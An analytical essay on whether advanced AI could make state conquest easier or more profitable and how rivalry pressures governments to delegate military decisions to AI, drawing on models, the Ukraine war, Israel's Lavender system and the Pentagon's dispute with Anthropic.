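Fear of conquest seems to have a strong effect on a fairly small group of states, those with a hostile neighbour that might want the whole country and enough money to arm themselves against it. Israel, Poland and the Baltic states belong to this group, as do South Korea and Taiwan, which Herbst described as shaped by constant external danger. This fear explains much less about great powers, poor states that can't raise the revenue, and rulers who are more afraid of their own officers.

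For most other states, the penalty for falling behind has been too small or too remote to prevent neglect. They may still be able to catch up. Atzili suspects that fixed borders do little harm to states that were already strong, and Europe's experience supports this. Germany let its army decline for a generation, but unlike Zaire, it kept its tax offices, factories and engineers. It then raised defence spending from 1.5 to 2.4 percent of output in four years.

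## Could advanced AI make conquest easier or more profitable?

The low death rate of states since 1945 is a poor guide to the future if AI changes what has kept it low. In the earlier formula, a conqueror's profit is the wealth it extracts (*E*) minus the costs of winning the war (*W*) and holding the country afterwards (*H*). Advanced AI could change all three. No country has yet used the kind of AI these arguments assume to conquer another, so almost none of the evidence comes from measurement. Most of it comes from models, and the boldest claims are conjecture.

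### Winning the war

Several writers expect the country that leads in AI to gain an overwhelming military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that AI would speed up weapons research and run robot factories that could build billions of drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), presented to the US Senate, gives a narrower example: a system so good at finding weaknesses in enemy computers that one cyber strike would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. These claims are all conjecture, and the comparison with the conquistadors leaves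 out smallpox and the many thousands of local allies who fought beside the Spanish.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that better ideas would turn into military power so easily. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and an army to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. The people making those decisions want different things and keep information from one another. Mitre similarly notes that adopting a new technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. These objections apply less to a government that lets AI run the factories and make the decisions. Fearon also argues that even an enormous economic lead from AI wouldn't let a country safely invade one that can retaliate with nuclear weapons,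 so the danger is mainly to countries without them.

If attackers and defenders both get AI, the result may depend on how many machines they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model an invasion across a front with ten possible points of attack in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* At most one division can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces.

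They also model the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. If the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender independently finds and fixes *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws left to exploit. The table works out both models for two equal sides, assuming the software has ten flaws.

| Divisions on each side, or flaws each side finds | Divisions that break through | Flaws the attacker can exploit |
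|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both enlarge their forces, the growth helps the attacker at first, because the defender still leaves gaps, and later helps the defender, who can then cover nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe think AI and robotics will in effect enlarge both sides' forces, and that the same pattern may hold for drone swarms. So AI could make conquest easier for some years and then harder.

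In the invasion model, even a small country can repel an attacker of any size with at least five divisions, because only one attacking division can fight at each point. This assumes that the two sides' divisions are equally good. If AI made each attacking division as effective as four of the defender's, the equivalent of three would get through at every point attacked.

A different model gives numbers much more weight. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the report's examples, in which 300 superb autonomous jets fight 950 cheap drones. In equal numbers, the jets could destroy nine drones for every jet lost, but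 they lose this battle because they are outnumbered more than three to one. The calculation appears to use Lanchester's square law, which dates from the First World War and multiplies a force's quality by the square of its numbers. This gives the jets a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500.

Under this law, a country with a tenth as many machines as its rival needs machines a hundred times as good to match it. This puts a small state at a severe disadvantage against a rival with automated factories. The two models differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's limits how many units can fight in one place and Lanchester's doesn't. Fighting in a mountain pass or on a landing beach is closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, while fighting in open sky is closer to Lanchester's.

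Even if AI favoured attackers, the effect on *W* might not be simple. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do little damage. A moderate advantage is worst for the states, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars that still happen are large.

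### Holding the country with machines

The political scientist Erik Gartzke offers another conjecture, that automation could revive empire by making occupation cheap. In *Democracy and Robots* (Gartzke, 2020), he suggests that a "second colonial era" may follow, in which countries with military robots dominate those that can't defend themselves against them. States can make, buy or take what they want, and Gartzke expects them to take more when taking is cheap. He imagines something like the occupation of Iraq, but with a more patient occupier.

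The savings would have to be large. In the earlier example, an occupier took $50 billion a year from a country of 40 million people and needed 800,000 troops to hold it. If each soldier costs $250,000 a year, the occupation costs $200 billion a year. Machines would have to replace three-quarters of the troops for the occupier to break even, not counting the cost of the machines.

The best-measured evidence on AI as a tool of control comes from governments using it on their own citizens. "AI-tocracy" (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But those governments already had police, officials and informants, which a foreign army may lack.

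Surveillance can also require more people. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities built a dense network of cameras and checkpoints and used software to pick out residents for police to investigate. Researchers who counted job advertisements found that the region also sought about 90,000 new security staff in a single year, or nearly four for every 1,000 of its roughly 24 million residents. When software flags thousands of people, someone has to question and detain them. Robots might eventually do some of that work, but the case doesn't support the idea that surveillance alone lets an occupier withdraw its soldiers.

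Israel guarded the edge of Gaza with fewer soldiers by equipping its fence with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable some of this equipment, broke through in dozens of places and led an attack that killed about 1,200 people. Guarding a border is different from governing a population, but an occupier that relied on machines would also be vulnerable to cheap attacks on them.

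Lyall and Wilson found that soldiers in mechanised armies know too little about the people around them to recognise insurgents. AI might supply some of that knowledge from phone records and cameras. But an army that watches villages from the air could understand them even less than one that drives through them.

Gartzke himself sees a limit to how easy automation could make occupation. If the occupier has hardly any soldiers to kill, people in the occupied country have more reason to attack its civilians. Part of *H* would then move from the occupied country to the occupier's own cities. For similar reasons, he argues in *Blood and robots* (2019) that automation would make conflict more frequent but less decisive.

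### What would be worth taking?

Modern conquerors have struggled to profit from skilled people who flee or refuse to cooperate, as Brooks argued. AI could make conquerors less dependent on those people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on AI chips, because a large group of AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce. A conqueror could then use its own AI agents in place of local engineers, and perhaps robots in place of local miners.

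This wouldn't make every conquest profitable, since the conqueror could have used the same machines at home. Suppose the machines would produce $140 billion a year in the captured country. If they could have produced $130 billion at home, the country adds only $10 billion. If a shortage of land or electricity would have limited them to $60 billion at home, it adds $80 billion. AI therefore raises *E* most if a shortage of land, energy or minerals limits growth.

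*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that countries have in the past turned a temporary technological lead into a lasting one by seizing land, and warns that something similar could happen with resources in space. On Earth, trade may remain easier than conquest. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American companies with abundant AI would earn the most by selling its services abroad. An AI system in America might, for example, tell workers in a German factory how to build robots. Forethought expects very large gains from such trade.

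The case for trade is strongest while manual work still requires people. Once robots can do that work too, a conqueror would have little need for the population. Gartzke notes that a conqueror can take land without its people by expelling or killing them. Past occupiers often had an economic reason not to, because they needed workers and taxpayers. If AI removed that reason, conquest could become more profitable and much worse for the conquered. This is speculative, but it suggests that the countries most at risk would be those with few people, valuable resources and no strong protector.

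### Outgrowing the world instead

A country with a large enough lead in AI might not need to conquer anyone. Forethought's argument, which it calls speculative, starts from the possibility that AI lets an economy turn output directly into more labour. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets bigger. In its simplest model, output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and grows at 3 percent a year at first, while the smaller grows at 1.5 percent. After 20 years it is 3.5 times as large, after 30 years 11 times, and after 33 years about 100 times. Physical limits would eventually stop this, and most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth so dramatically.

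Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because the others can combine into one larger economy. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all of them together. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half between them.

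Forethought's main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology, since companies would want to sell it and rivals could take apart any robot they bought. A LessWrong reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying might not help the followers much, because leaks and spying happen at human speed and wouldn't become a hundred times faster just because the leader's progress did.

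*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) tests the argument with thousands of simulated contests between a leader and a follower. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on how long its head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. In about a fifth of runs, the two tended back towards parity. These shares aren't forecasts, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to simulate. In 96 percent of the extreme cases, the technological lead was self-reinforcing, which happens when one parameter is above zero. Sytsma drew that parameter uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead was self-reinforcing by assumption in five-eighths of all runs.

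The simulations are more useful for comparing how followers could respond. Sytsma tested a package of measures to slow the leader, including restrictions on its access to chips, starting when the leader was already five times as rich. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of the cases where the technological lead didn't reinforce itself, but in only 6 percent of the cases where it did.

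Sytsma doesn't claim that such a rich country could force others to obey, but it could presumably afford a far larger army, which would lower *W* if it wanted territory. Even if it didn't want territory, its rivals could lose nearly all their relative power while every state survived and no border moved.

Rivals that saw this coming might act first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would raise fears of a shifting balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to sabotage the leader's AI projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Such strikes would fall short of conquest, but some of the most important factories and data centres are in smaller countries, and a rival might decide to seize those instead of destroying them.

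## How hard does rivalry push states to hand decisions to AI?

The rates since 1945 give a rough value for *pL*, the loss a government should expect each year from lagging behind its rivals. A state that keeps up avoids only part of each danger, because some attacks, such as the land seizures that Altman and Lee traced to officers' ambitions, have little to do with weakness. According to Responsible Statecraft (2021), Downes observes that the states easiest to overthrow are too weak to pose much of a threat. Weakness therefore makes a state easier to attack but also gives a rival less reason to attack it.

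Nobody has measured how much of each danger a state would remove by keeping up with its rivals, so the table below shows results for 10, 25 and 50 percent. The weights used to add the dangers together are also assumptions: 1 for the destruction of a country, 0.2 for the overthrow of its government, and 0.01 for an attempt to seize part of its territory.

The exposed state in the table lies between two rivals, has an active territorial dispute and has no ally. Schultz's 24 active disputes involve at most 48 states, about a quarter of all states. If those states bore all the risk of violent death and regime change, their rates would be four times the average. Fazal's result for buffer states multiplies the risk of violent death by a further 2.4. For attempts to take territory, the table uses the earlier figure of about 2 percent a year for neighbours with an unresolved dispute.

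| | Yearly chance | Removed if the share is 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical state: violent death | 0.033% | 0.003% | 0.008% | 0.017% |
| Typical state: attempt on part of its territory | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Typical state: foreign-imposed regime change | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.075% | 0.15% |
| Typical state: all three, weighted by loss | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| Exposed state: violent death | 0.32% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.16% |
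| Exposed state: attempt on part of its territory | 2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Exposed state: foreign-imposed regime change | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Exposed state: all three, weighted by loss | 0.58% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.29% |

The weighted rows give *pL* as a fraction of a country per year. If keeping up halves each danger, lagging is as bad for a typical state as a 1 in 2,000 chance of destruction each year, and for an exposed state as a chance of about 1 in 350. Counting lost territory ten times as heavily raises the typical state's figure by only about half, since most of the loss comes from regime change and state death.

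### Room to keep people in charge

On these numbers, rivalry gives most governments little reason to delegate decisions they would rather keep. A typical state gains from delegating only if *D*, the yearly harm it expects from trusting AI, is smaller than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the country. *D* includes ordinary failures, such as strikes on the wrong people or a clash that no one ordered, as well as the small chance of a disaster. A government that isn't confident the total is below that threshold would do better to keep those decisions and accept a slower army.

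A cautious government also has time to wait. It could spend five or ten years seeing which of other armies' systems fail, then copy the ones that work.

Governments might still hand decisions to AI to save money or to keep their own soldiers out of danger, but rivals aren't forcing them to act on those reasons.

### Four reasons to think the pressure is stronger

Leaders buy weapons based on the danger they perceive, not on how often states are destroyed. A president who overestimates the danger tenfold will act as if a typical country were in more danger than an exposed one really is. Leaders also weigh losses differently from their countries. If being overthrown counts as a total loss, the typical leader's penalty for lagging rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 600. This is a good objection to using the estimate to forecast what leaders will do, but a weaker argument that states must delegate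 decisions to AI, because mistaken fears can be corrected. Fear has also varied over time and between countries, as Europe's long neglect of its armies showed.

A more technical objection is that the rates are low because states do keep up with their rivals. The table multiplies the danger by a share that can't exceed 100 percent, which makes sense for a state that already lags. But suppose a well-armed state has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of being conquered, and lagging would raise it to 2 percent. Lagging would then add 1.9 percentage points, which is 19 times the current danger and more than any share in the table could show. South Korea may well be such a state. For most others, the record of countries that neglected their armies is a better guide, and nearly all of those countries survived. Some had a strong protector, though, so their safety depended on the protector keeping up.

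The estimate is also of very little use for great powers, which compete for influence and have almost no fear of conquest. Suppose falling behind in AI gave the United States or China an even chance each year of losing influence worth 1 percent of the country. Then *pL* would be 0.5 percent, more than the exposed state's 0.29 percent. This objection seems the hardest of the four to answer with the record of state deaths. The best reply is that states can often regain influence and that they lose it slowly, which gives a government time to notice that it has delegated too little. Two powers that don't expect to destroy each other should also find it easier to agree on limits, but neither point shows that the pressure is small.

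Finally, one catastrophe could outweigh centuries of low yearly risk, particularly if AI makes conquest easier. A 10 percent chance that AI brings back the old rate of violent state death would nearly triple a typical state's yearly risk, from 0.033 to 0.09 percent. Governments should take that seriously, but they should apply the same reasoning to *D*, because delegation could also cause a catastrophe, for example if a system classified a false alarm as an attack by a nuclear power. About half of the states that died violently later came back, but a nuclear war might leave little to restore.

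### Who is delegating?

Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan and South Korea should be ahead in handing decisions to AI if the danger of conquest drives it, while the United States and China should be ahead if the main driver is competition for influence.

Ukraine is the clearest case of delegation in weapons. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. A pilot flies the drone and selects a target, such as a vehicle. A small onboard computer then locks on and steers for up to the last 500 metres without the pilot's help. Its neural network learned to recognise targets from hours of combat footage. The technology still could not fully replace the operator in September 2026, according to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*. Ukraine also uses AI to manage the wider battle, through its Delta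 system and its work with Palantir, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

Ukraine has two immediate reasons to hand decisions to AI. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's equipment. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold its front line. Ukraine has both problems because it is fighting to avoid conquest. Russia is in no immediate danger of conquest, but it faces the same jamming and has responded in much the same way. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for targets and choose among them by itself. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, expects the war to push both sides further.

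Israel has delegated more to AI in targeting. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that the system picks targets and said analysts check each one independently. Either way, Hamas could kill many Israelis but had no means of conquering Israel, so the danger of conquest doesn't explain Israel's use of the system well.

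Taiwan and South Korea fit the theory worst. Both face a neighbour that claims their whole territory, yet neither has publicly gone as far as Ukraine in handing decisions to AI. South Korea developed a sentry gun in the 2000s that can find and track people near its northern border, but a soldier is supposed to authorise any shot. Taiwan signed an agreement in 2025 for drone software that Ukrainian forces already use, and is still building up its stock of drones.

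The great powers have concentrated on using AI for planning and analysis. The American military confirmed that it used AI tools in its conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) describes contract records that show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In China, university researchers said in 2025 that a planning system based on DeepSeek's model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That result shows the system's speed in a laboratory, but we can't tell from it whether any Chinese commander relies on the system.

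Neither prediction fits these countries very well. Being at war predicts delegation better than being in danger of conquest does, at least for weapons and targeting. But six or seven countries are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is biased towards countries whose wars attract reporters. China and Taiwan could both have systems that outsiders haven't seen.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

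In the United States, the most public fight over limits on military AI has been between the government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

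Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. His department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

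Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results:

- **California.** A judge blocked the government's measures in late March, as Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported. In August the court found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The judge described the government's record of reasons as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
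- **Washington, D.C.** The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the procurement law. It didn't want judges managing the military's AI supply during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called this a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon).

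On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November.

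The department began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts, and 90 percent of it had moved by 10 September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to move the rest within weeks and were already deploying advanced models tuned for military use. An army can thus take about seven months to replace a supplier that insists on limits. This fits Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems much better than his claim about countries being outcompeted.

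It is less clear that the government was trying to remove human control. It demanded the freedom to use Claude for anything lawful, which would allow it to delegate more decisions to AI but not require it to. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). That argument is about who sets the limits on Claude's use, and it would apply just as well if the United States had no rivals.

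Two of the judges at the May hearing also worried about the technology itself. Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason to let the department drop a supplier it didn't trust. It is at least as good a reason to require an officer's approval before a model can use a weapon, whichever company built the model.

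### Adopting AI without giving up control

A state can adopt AI and still have people make the decisions, so rivalry pushes states harder to adopt AI than to hand decisions to it. The table shows the estimated penalty for falling behind altogether. If an army with AI could get nine-tenths of the military benefit while officers still checked every strike, it would give up only the last tenth by keeping those checks. Assuming the penalty shrinks in proportion, the exposed state's penalty of 1 in 350 becomes about 1 in 3,500. The nine-tenths figure is invented, and the true fraction probably varies a great deal from one task to another.

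In targeting and planning, a state can often keep humans in control by adding staff. If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, ten officers can keep up. The check delays each strike by ten minutes, which matters little for a bridge but a lot for a moving missile launcher. Rich countries can afford the officers. Ukraine is short of people, so it finds the same control much harder to maintain. A state in danger may therefore delegate more because it has too few people left to make the decisions.

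Staff can't help when there is no time to react or no connection to the weapon. Ships have had guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades, because a crew would react too late. A jammed drone has to steer itself or miss. A person can still choose the target beforehand, as the Ukrainian pilot does, and the drone then steers itself for only a few seconds over a few hundred metres. Letting a drone search an area for its own targets is a much bigger step, and jamming pushes armies towards it because the pilot may lose the link before finding anything to hit.

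Human control can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If commanders add systems that propose more targets but keep the same number of officers, each officer may end up with only 20 seconds per target. To judge an army's claim that humans make the final decisions, we would need to know how long they spend on each one and how often they reject a proposed target.
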